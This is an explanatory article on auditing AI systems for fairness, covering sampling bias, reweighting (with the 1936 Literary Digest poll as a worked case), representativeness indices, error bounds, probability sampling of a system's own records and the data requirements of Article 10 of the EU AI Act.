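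A rough estimate may still help someone decide whether to keep looking. El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated inspections by two people and found that a corrected version of the formula led to better decisions about reinspecting a document than the usual practice of never reinspecting. Their result concerns whether to do more work, and a low estimate is still poor grounds for announcing that a system has few failures left. The number of kinds of failure also doesn't give an error rate, since one kind may affect a single applicant and another thousands.

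Census offices use the same formula to estimate how many people they have missed. The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) describes how the US Census Bureau interviews a separate sample of households after each census and checks how many of the people in the sample also appear in the census. To keep the two counts independent, the bureau draws up a new list of addresses for the follow-up survey. It also calculates the estimate separately for groups such as renters and homeowners, because some are easier to count than others.

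The 2020 US census undercounted the total population by an estimated 0.24 percent, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. But it overcounted non-Hispanic White people by 1.64 percent, and undercounted Black people by 3.30 percent, Hispanic people by 4.99 percent, and American Indians and Alaska Natives on reservations by 5.64 percent. These opposite errors cancelled in the total but remained large for particular groups.

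Even these estimates can miss people left out of both counts. Estimates based mainly on birth, death and migration records show a larger undercount of children under five than the follow-up survey does. One possible reason is that families who leave a small child off the census form also leave the child out of the follow-up interview.

Tam and Holmberg (2026), in *A Total Statistical Error Framework for Comparing Census Data Collection Methods*, studied this problem with records from the 2021 Australian census and a simulated follow-up survey. They estimated the share of people whom a census had both counted and placed at the right address. When people who had not answered the census were also likely to skip the survey, the estimates for some subgroups were severely biased. Accounting for who had not answered the census removed about 90 percent of the bias. A census office can make this correction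 because it usually knows which dwellings did not reply, but stakeholders who collect cases from whoever contacts them have no record of who did not.

### Several auditors testing one system

Researchers have also studied what happens when several auditors test the same AI system. The simulations of de Vos, Dhasade and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness Auditing with Multi-Agent Collaboration*, gave each auditor one characteristic to check, such as gender or age, and a limited number of questions to put to the system. The auditor then estimated the difference in approval rates between two groups. De Vos and colleagues compared three arrangements:

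- The auditors work alone.
- They choose their questions separately and share the answers afterwards.
- They agree in advance which questions to ask, then share the answers.

The simulations used the German Credit records, ProPublica's data on 6,172 defendants and Folktables, a dataset of about 5.9 million records. De Vos and colleagues treated the outcomes in each dataset as an AI system's decisions rather than training any systems themselves. They therefore knew the true gaps and could measure the auditors' errors.

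When two auditors shared answers, their average error fell by 17.4 to 24.6 percent. Each answer can serve both auditors, because a person one auditor picked to test for gender also has an age. The improvement is about what one would expect from a bigger sample, since doubling the number of random cases reduces random error by about 29 percent.

Asking about people at random and sharing the answers afterwards was simpler and more dependable than agreeing on the questions in advance, which worked about as well for two auditors but could be worse for five. When they agreed in advance, the auditors divided people into every combination of their characteristics and asked an equal number of questions about each combination. Five characteristics with two values each make 32 combinations, so even a combination that includes a third of all people gets only about 3 percent of the questions, and the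 estimate for that large group becomes unreliable.

These results support collaboration, but they don't show that one-sided tests correct one another. Every auditor could ask about anyone in the dataset, so nobody was outside the sampling frame. All the auditors also worked for the same organisation and wanted an accurate estimate.

Biswas and colleagues came closer to the situation of separate stakeholders in October 2026. In one experiment, they divided a collection of online comments among 20 auditors, who used them to test a language model that flagged toxic comments. When the auditors had similar mixtures of comments, the middle 90 percent of their measured gaps spanned 14 percentage points. When the mixtures were very different, the span was 181 points out of a possible 200, and many auditors found a gap in the wrong direction.

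Averaging the gaps found by different auditors does not correct for one-sided test sets. Suppose a developer finds 45 errors among 900 men (5 percent) and 10 among 100 women (10 percent), while an advocacy group finds 3 errors among 10 men (30 percent) and 30 among 200 women (15 percent). The developer's gap is 5 points against women and the group's is 15 points against men, so the average is 5 points against men. Pooling the counts gives 48 errors among 910 men (5.3 percent) and 40 among 300 women (13.3 percent), a gap of 8 points against women. The average is wrong because it gives the error rate for the group's 10 men as much weight as the rate for the developer's 900.

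Adding up the counts gives exactly the gap that one auditor with everyone's cases would find. Biswas and colleagues assume that the honest auditors' cases together make up the whole population the system serves. That was true in their experiments because they had divided up a complete collection, but it is in doubt when the auditors are real stakeholders.

Biswas and colleagues' experiments also show that a party with an interest in the result could easily distort a simple total. Two auditors who reported invented counts made a clearly unfair model look fair, even though 20 others were honest. Discarding the most unusual results is a poor defence, because an honest auditor who covers an unusual group also gets unusual results. The researchers instead had the auditors report in stages, and gave less weight to those whose later reports didn't fit their own earlier ones. This can expose someone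 who keeps adjusting invented figures, but it can't supply cases that no auditor has.

### Adding up the results or requiring a pass on each test

Instead of pooling the tests, a regulator could require the system to pass each stakeholder's test separately, as Lopez-Paz and colleagues do in their definition of fairness. Suppose the passing score in the three-group example is 90 percent correct. The system passes the lender's test with 94.25 percent and the advocacy group's with 92.5 percent. If somebody adds the 100 cases from group C as a separate test, the system gets 70 percent on it and fails. If the regulator pools all 11,100 cases, the system gets 93.9 percent and passes.

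Pooling therefore hides a failure concentrated in a small group, and it gives the most influence to whoever submits the most cases. A lender that disliked the advocacy group's result could dilute it by adding 100,000 easy cases. If the system had to pass every test, those extra cases would not change the group's result.

But requiring a pass on every test misses other problems. A failure in group C shows up only if somebody submits a test consisting mainly of C. Even a perfectly representative test of all applicants would be only 10 percent C, and the system would pass it with 91.5 percent correct. The rule also doesn't detect gaps between groups that both pass. The system passes separate tests of A and B, at 95 and 90 percent, although it is wrong twice as often about B as about A.

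The rule can also fail an adequate system by chance. Suppose the system judges 92 percent of cases correctly in every group, and ten parties each test it on 100 random cases with a passing score of 90 percent. It has about an 18 percent chance of failing any one test, and only about a one in seven chance of passing all ten. Larger tests or a lower passing score would reduce this risk, but small groups often can't provide enough cases for large tests, and a lower passing score would let more inadequate systems pass.

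A developer could avoid much of this by publishing the number of cases and the error rate for each group, combined across all parties. For the invented lender, before anyone tested C, the table would show 9,000 cases from A, 2,000 from B and none from C. But it would include a row for C only if its author already knew that people in C were applying for loans.

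## Can a one-sided test set be repaired, or must the examples be drawn another way?

The Literary Digest could have improved its 1936 forecast without polling more people. Each ballot asked how the recipient had voted in 1932 as well as how they meant to vote in November, and the official 1932 result was public. In 2017 the survey statisticians Sharon Lohr and Michael Brick used these answers to weight the poll so that respondents' 1932 votes matched the official result. The weighted poll predicted the right winner but still badly understated Roosevelt's support.

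### Reweighting the 1936 ballots

Of the respondents who said they had voted in 1932, 50.7 percent reported a Republican vote. In the actual election, the Republicans got 39.65 percent. Chance and colleagues retrace Lohr and Brick's correction:

1. Divide each party's real 1932 share by its share among the respondents. This gives 0.3965 / 0.5070 = 0.782 for Republicans and 0.574 / 0.480, or 1.197 before rounding the shares, for Democrats. For Socialists and others the ratio is 2.228.
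2. Multiply each group of replies by its ratio, so that 1,000 former Republican voters count as 782 and 1,000 former Democratic voters as 1,197.
3. Choose a ratio for people who had not voted in 1932 or left the question blank. Lohr and Brick used 0.871 for Landon's supporters and 1.1275 for Roosevelt's, which is close to the average ratio among each candidate's other supporters.
4. Add up the weighted replies for each candidate.

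The counts below follow from the version of this exercise in Runestone Academy's textbook.

| Reported vote in 1932 | Landon, replies | Landon, weighted | Roosevelt, replies | Roosevelt, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican | 920,225 | 719,616 | 142,942 | 111,781 |
| Democratic | 250,059 | 299,321 | 714,194 | 854,890 |
| Socialist or other | 6,454 | 14,380 | 19,142 | 42,648 |
| None, or left blank | 116,931 | 101,847 | 96,619 | 108,938 |
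| Total | 1,293,669 | 1,135,163 | 972,897 | 1,118,257 |

Roosevelt's share of the two-party vote rises from 42.9 to 49.6 percent, when he actually won 62.5 percent. (Chance and colleagues print the weighted shares as 0.504 for Landon and 0.500 for Roosevelt, which add up to more than one. The counts confirm Landon's figure and give 0.496 for Roosevelt.)

Landon therefore still led the weighted national count, and Roosevelt came out ahead only in electoral votes. When Lohr and Brick applied the ratios to individual states, ten of them, including California and New York, moved from Landon to Roosevelt. That gave Roosevelt 26 states and 276 of the 531 electoral votes, ten more than he needed. In the actual election he won 523. If either California or New York had stayed with Landon, the weighted poll would still have named the wrong winner. Lohr and Brick also tried predicting each state's vote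 from how the 1928 and 1932 polls had compared with the results, and this method gave Roosevelt only 22 states.

The correction probably fell so far short because people who had turned against Roosevelt were keener to return the card than those who still supported him. In the table, among respondents who now backed Landon or Roosevelt, about 26 percent of former Democratic voters had switched to Landon, while only 13 percent of former Republican voters had switched to Roosevelt. If everyone who voted for the two parties in 1932 had switched at these rates, Roosevelt would have had about 19 million votes from them, but he received 27.75 million in all. The total number of votes cast rose by only about 6 million, so new voters can hardly explain the difference. Weighting gave former Democratic voters their proper share of the sample, but it could not correct for differences between those who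 replied and those who didn't.

Some people saw before the election that such a correction was possible. In the Digest's final report, reprinted by History Matters, the editors quoted The Nation's remark that a poll recording both votes "offers the raw material for as careful a prognostication" as anyone could make. On 28 October 1936, The New York Times printed a letter headlined "Refiguring the Digest Poll", whose writer had found Roosevelt in the lead. The Digest published its figures unweighted three days later.

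In his 2021 blog post *The Xbox before its time*, the statistician Andrew Gelman argues that teachers should use the poll to show what adjustment can do. He points out that every poll is a non-probability sample once we count the people who don't reply, so warning students against such samples does little good. That is fair to pollsters, who can't force anyone to answer. But the Digest had an advantage that few fairness testers share, because an official count showed how a representative group of respondents would have voted in 1932.

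Pollsters have since had more success with weighting. *The Mythical Swing Voter* (2014) reports that an opt-in survey largely agreed with standard telephone polls after weighting for known demographic skews, and that adjusting for more characteristics improved it further. The paper recommends weighting by party because willingness to answer can differ between parties.

Another method corrects a poll using the bias estimated from an earlier survey. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) examines a 2024 election poll that had nonresponse bias even though its sample was matched to the population. The paper proposes estimating the data defect correlation from a 2016 survey, using it in Meng's identity to calculate the error, and subtracting that error from the 2024 figures. This works only if the bias stays about the same, and the Digest's bias changed greatly between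 1932 and 1936.

### What weighting needs

Weighting can correct a fairness test under three conditions. The tester must know each group's share of the target population. The test set must contain some cases from every group. And within each group, the sampled people must resemble the unsampled ones on what the test measures.

The earlier lending system misjudges 2 percent of applicants with long credit histories and 14 percent of those with short ones. Half of the women who apply have short histories, so the true error rate for women is 8 percent. A developer tests the system on 1,000 women, of whom only 100 have short histories. It makes 18 mistakes on the 900 women with long histories and 14 on the other 100, so the measured error rate is 3.2 percent.

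To correct this, the developer divides each group's share of the population by its share of the test set:

- long histories: 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.556
- short histories: 0.5 / 0.1 = 5
- weighted mistakes: 18 × 0.556 + 14 × 5 = 80

Eighty mistakes in 1,000 cases is 8 percent, the true rate. The correction makes the estimate less precise, because 100 women now account for half of the result. The effective sample size is n / Σ(q²/p), where n is the number of cases, q is a group's share of the population and p is its share of the test set. Here it is 1,000 / (0.25/0.9 + 0.25/0.1) = 360.

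The result is right only because the 100 women were typical of women with short histories. If the bank had instead lent to the most obviously reliable women with short histories, the system might have misjudged only 6 of the 100. The weighted mistakes would then be 10 + 30 = 40, and the error rate would appear to be 4 percent, half the true figure. If an advocacy group had gathered the 100 cases from complaints, the error rate would appear too high, because the sample would contain too many failures and weighting would count each of them five times.

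Testers also cannot always find the population shares. Outside mortgage lending, for example, American lenders are generally not allowed to ask applicants about race, so they can only estimate each racial group's share.

A group with no cases in the test set cannot be weighted up, because there are no cases to multiply. *balance* (Sarig, Galili and Eilat, 2023), a paper on Meta's survey-weighting software, gives the example of a survey of North America that includes only people in the United States. However much the researchers know about the Americans they surveyed, they probably cannot weight those answers to represent Canadians.

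A tester can always merge a group with no test examples into a similar group, but the similarity is a guess. In the earlier example of three groups of applicants, nobody had tested group C, whose true error rate was 30 percent. If the tester assumed that C was like B, with an error rate of 10 percent, the overall estimate would be 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 = 6.5 percent, instead of the true 8.5 percent. The gap between A and C would appear to be 5 points instead of 25.

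### Looking for empty groups

Anyone who knows the population shares can check for empty groups before weighting. Hadfield and Konya (2026), in *The Global Representativeness Index*, propose a pair of measures for doing so. The index compares each group's share of the sample, p, with its share of the population, q:

index = 1 − ½ × Σ|p − q|

A score of 1 means the two sets of shares match exactly. A score of 0.7 means 30 percent of the sample would have to move to other groups to make them match. The companion measure, the Diversity Score, is the share of groups with at least one member in the sample. It includes only groups whose expected number of members in a sample of that size is at least one.

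Hadfield and Konya applied the index to seven rounds of Global Dialogues, an online survey of public attitudes to AI with about 1,000 people in each round. The average score was 0.99 for gender alone, 0.83 for continents and 0.60 for countries. It fell to 0.34 when they divided people by country, gender and age together. So a sample can look balanced on each characteristic and still lack, say, older women from most countries.

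Part of the low score was unavoidable, since 1,000 people can't fill some 2,700 groups in the right proportions. In simulations, the best possible score was about 0.79, and the survey reached roughly 43 percent of that. Some large probability surveys scored even lower when compared with the world's population because they covered few countries. Those low scores are weak evidence of how well they surveyed the countries they did cover.

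These scores describe people who answered questions about AI, not how fairly any AI system treats people, and Hadfield and Konya did not use them to correct a fairness test. But the same arithmetic works for a test set. In the three-group example, the lender's applicants were 70 percent A, 20 percent B and 10 percent C, while its test set was 85 percent A and 15 percent B, with none from C. The test set's score is 1 − ½ × (0.15 + 0.05 + 0.10) = 0.85, which Hadfield and Konya's scale rates "Excellent", even though the test set omits the group that the lender's system treated worst. The Diversity Score would reveal the omission, since the test set includes only two of the three groups.

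Neither number measures whether the people within a group are typical of it, as Hadfield and Konya acknowledge. Both also leave out any group that the tester never thought to list.

### Setting limits on the error

A tester who can't correct an error may still be able to say how large it could be. The simplest limits come from assuming the best and the worst about every missing case. These limits are safe but often too wide to be useful, like the range of 10 to 86 percent for Roosevelt's support on the Digest's mailing list. Narrower limits require assumptions about how people came to be in the data.

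Liu, Wang and Altman (2026), in *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, devised a method for systems that learn from the records of a few hospitals and then serve a whole country. They wanted to know the worst error rate to expect among the country's patients. They made two main assumptions about the records:

- Some set of characteristics, such as income, education and disability, determined who got into them. Among people alike in all of these, getting in had nothing to do with their health or anything else the system uses.
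- Every kind of person in the country had some chance of being in them.

The researchers need full population data on at least one characteristic that affected selection, such as age, but only the average and spread of the others. A search procedure then picks out which of the others probably mattered.

The method weights the sampled patients twice. The ordinary weight, w, corrects for the characteristic with full population data. The extra weight, φ, allows for the worst that the others could do. Suppose age is fully known, and employment also affected who got into the records. Among sampled 50-year-olds, patients with a certain medical history who later developed heart disease make up 4 percent overall, but 10 percent of the unemployed. If the assumptions hold, such patients can't make up more than 10 percent of all 50-year-olds in the country, whatever the unemployment rate. The method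 therefore counts each of them as 10 / 4 = 2.5 patients. The limit is then:

upper limit = average of (w × φ × error) over the sampled patients

It tends to be too high, because it assumes the worst about every kind of patient at once.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on 255,612 participants in All of Us, an American health research programme. They simulated biased selection from this group, so they knew the true error for the whole group. The limit held in 97 percent of the tests, while the best standard weighting method gave a figure at least as high as the true error, within a small tolerance, in 82 percent. This comparison favours the new method, because standard weighting aims at the true error and should fall below it fairly often. More impressively, the limits were usually close enough to the true error to be informative. They exceeded it by an average of 0.06 on log loss, a score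 that penalises confident wrong predictions most heavily, and by no more than 0.17 in 95 percent of the tests.

They also ran a test with real selection, comparing emergency patients at one Boston hospital with the All of Us participants. For high blood pressure and diabetes, where they could check, the limit was close to the true error. However, it can be too low when the sample is small or the selection was very strong.

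The assumptions fit some stakeholder test sets much better than others. A bank that refuses everyone below a fixed score gives those people no chance of entering the test set, so the method can't set a limit for them. It can't set one for a group with no examples either, for the same reason. A test set built from complaints violates the other assumption, because people submit their cases when they think the system has judged them wrongly.

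Liu and colleagues also set limits on a system's overall error rather than on a fairness gap. To limit the gap, a tester would need the lowest and highest possible error rates for each group. If the rate is between 6 and 12 percent for women and between 5 and 9 percent for men, the women's rate could be anywhere from 7 points higher than the men's to 3 points lower. The tester would have to report that the data don't show which sex fares worse.

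### Drawing cases from the system's own records

Weighting and limits are both ways to make up for not knowing how cases got into the test. A tester who draws a probability sample sets every case's chance of selection in advance. For an AI system already in use, the natural list to sample from is the record of every case it has handled.

The chances don't have to be equal. In 1952 the statisticians Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published a formula that corrects for unequal ones:

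estimated average = (1/N) × Σ(y/π)

N is the number of cases in the frame, y is the result for a sampled case (1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise), and π is that case's chance of selection. A case with a one in thirty chance stands for itself and 29 others, so it counts 30 times. The *Horvitz–Thompson estimator* is right on average over all the samples the tester might have drawn.

Suppose a hiring program screens 10,000 applications in a month, including 1,000 from people who have taken a career break. The tester draws 300 applications at random from those 1,000 and 300 from the other 9,000. A panel then reads each one and judges whether the program's decision was correct.

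| | No career break | Career break |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Drawn at random | 300 | 300 |
| Chance of selection (π) | 1/30 | 3/10 |
| Times each case counts (1/π) | 30 | 3.33 |
| Mistakes found | 6 | 42 |
| Estimated mistakes in all applications | 180 | 140 |

The program made an estimated 320 mistakes, or 3.2 percent. Without the weights, the tester would have reported 48 mistakes in 600 cases, or 8 percent. The error rate was 2 percent for people without a career break and 14 percent for those with one, a gap of 12 points with a margin of error of about four points. If the tester had drawn all 600 cases without regard to group, only about 60 would have come from people with career breaks, and the margin would have been about twice as wide.

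These weights serve the same purpose as those for the Digest's ballots. Lohr and Brick, however, had to infer theirs from the 1932 vote and hope that the people who replied resembled those who didn't. The hiring tester sets each example's chance of being selected beforehand, so the correction doesn't depend on such a resemblance.

The image-sharing site Pinterest has used a design of this kind every day for more than a year. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates what share of views on the site go to material that breaks its rules. Such material is rare, so a plain random sample would contain little of it. Pinterest gives an item a higher chance of selection if many people saw it or if a safety model rates it as risky, and then weights the results to correct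 for these unequal chances. Every item has some chance of selection, even those the model rates as harmless. If the model is poor, the estimate becomes less precise but not biased.

The results correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports, which is further evidence that reports are a poor guide to how common a problem is. The company keeps the rates confidential, so outsiders can't check them, and it measures rule-breaking rather than unfairness. But it can use one daily sample to make separate estimates for different countries and parts of the site, and a fairness tester could divide cases by group in the same way.

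A random draw doesn't guarantee correct labels. Pinterest has a language model label the sampled items. Dobi and colleagues show that if one item in 1,000 breaks a rule, and the model wrongly flags one harmless item in 1,000, about half of the items it flags will be harmless. They therefore check the model against human judgments on a random subset of the same sample, rather than on convenient examples.

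A bank could fill in some of its missing repayment outcomes by approving a random 5 percent of the people it would otherwise refuse and counting each of them 20 times. The bank would lose money on those who defaulted, and the estimates would be imprecise unless it approved many people, but it would have evidence about people its repayment records otherwise leave out.

In a simulation by Kawano and colleagues, bias persisted as the sample grew. They recommend probability samples for any AI evaluation that reports results by group, and they warn that the selected cases alone aren't enough to tell whether a later correction has worked. Their recommendation seems right wherever the records are available, and deployed systems normally keep them.

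Even a perfect random sample of the system's records has a coverage gap, because it includes only people the system handled. To learn about people who never reached the system, the tester must also sample from another list, such as a list of addresses, and combine the two samples as in a multiple-frame survey.

### Letting stakeholders choose the questions and chance choose the cases

Random selection can waste what stakeholders know. An advocacy group may have noticed that a hiring program treats people with career breaks badly, when the developer would never have thought of dividing the records that way. A better design would use this knowledge to decide what to examine, and leave the choice of individual cases to chance:

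1. Stakeholders name the groups and the kinds of failure that worry them.
2. The tester fixes the frame, then gives the named groups a higher chance of selection and everyone else a lower one.
3. A random draw picks the cases. An outsider should run it or be able to repeat it, since the developer holds the records and gains from a good result.
4. If the test needs answers from people, the tester follows up some of those who stay silent.
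5. The tester publishes a statement of the frame, including who could not have been selected, how many cases had no correct answer, and how many tests were run in all.

Naming a group doesn't bias the result in the way that picking its members does. If the advocacy group is wrong about career breaks, the random cases will probably show little or no gap. But testing a long list of groups risks false alarms. With 50 comparisons and the usual 95 percent standard, chance alone would produce two or three apparent gaps even if the system treated every group equally, so the tester should check any surprising result on a new random sample.

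Small groups are a harder problem. Kawano and colleagues estimate results for many groups at once by moving each imprecise estimate toward what the other groups would predict. This reduced overall error on two datasets where every answer was known. But it can mislead a fairness tester, because the group she is interested in may really differ from the others. Suppose a few cases put one group's error rate at 30 percent, while the other groups suggest 8. Weighting the two equally gives an estimate of 19 percent, which removes half of the difference. Drawing more cases from that group would be safer where enough exist.

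The follow-up can be small. Suppose the tester writes to 600 randomly chosen applicants to learn whether the hiring program misread their qualifications. Of these, 240 reply, and 36 of them (15 percent) can show that it did. The tester then picks 60 of the 360 silent applicants at random and telephones them until they answer. Fifteen of the 60 had the same problem. Each of the 60 represents six silent applicants, so the estimate is (36 + 15 × 6) / 600 = 21 percent, compared with the 15 percent the tester would have reported without the follow-up.

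This works fully only if nearly all of the 60 respond. In the American violence survey, 6.4 percent took part in the follow-up, and a follow-up with a response rate that low has a serious nonresponse problem of its own.

Researchers and companies have tried most of these parts separately. Pinterest draws random samples from a live system with unequal chances of selection. The loan studies by Luo and colleagues let members of the public choose which groups to compare, though not from a deployed system's records. Survey researchers have long followed up with people who don't reply, and Sony's datasheet lists who could not be included in its photograph collection. Nobody seems to have published a fairness test that combines all of these parts, so it is not known what one would cost or whether developers would open their records for it.

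### What European law will require

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act sets standards for the data used to train, validate and test high-risk AI systems, including those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. As adopted in 2024, it requires the data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. The data must have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the system is meant to be used, and must take account of the place and setting of that use. The provider also has to examine the data for likely biases and identify gaps that could prevent compliance.

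The most useful part of Article 10 of the EU AI Act is the duty to look for gaps in the data, because it requires a provider to compare its test set with the people the system will be used on. But the article doesn't define "sufficiently representative", which could mean matching the population's proportions or merely including every group. It also doesn't require the provider to select cases randomly or let anyone else help choose them. A provider could therefore comply with a test set it assembled alone, and Article 10 itself doesn't require it to publish the gaps it finds.

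These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them. The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. The National Law Review reports that the rules will now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for employment, education and credit, from 2 December 2027. They will apply to high-risk systems built into other products from 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a leasing trade body.

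The same amendment widens the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). That could remove a practical obstacle, since testers must know each person's group to calculate a fairness gap or weight a test set.
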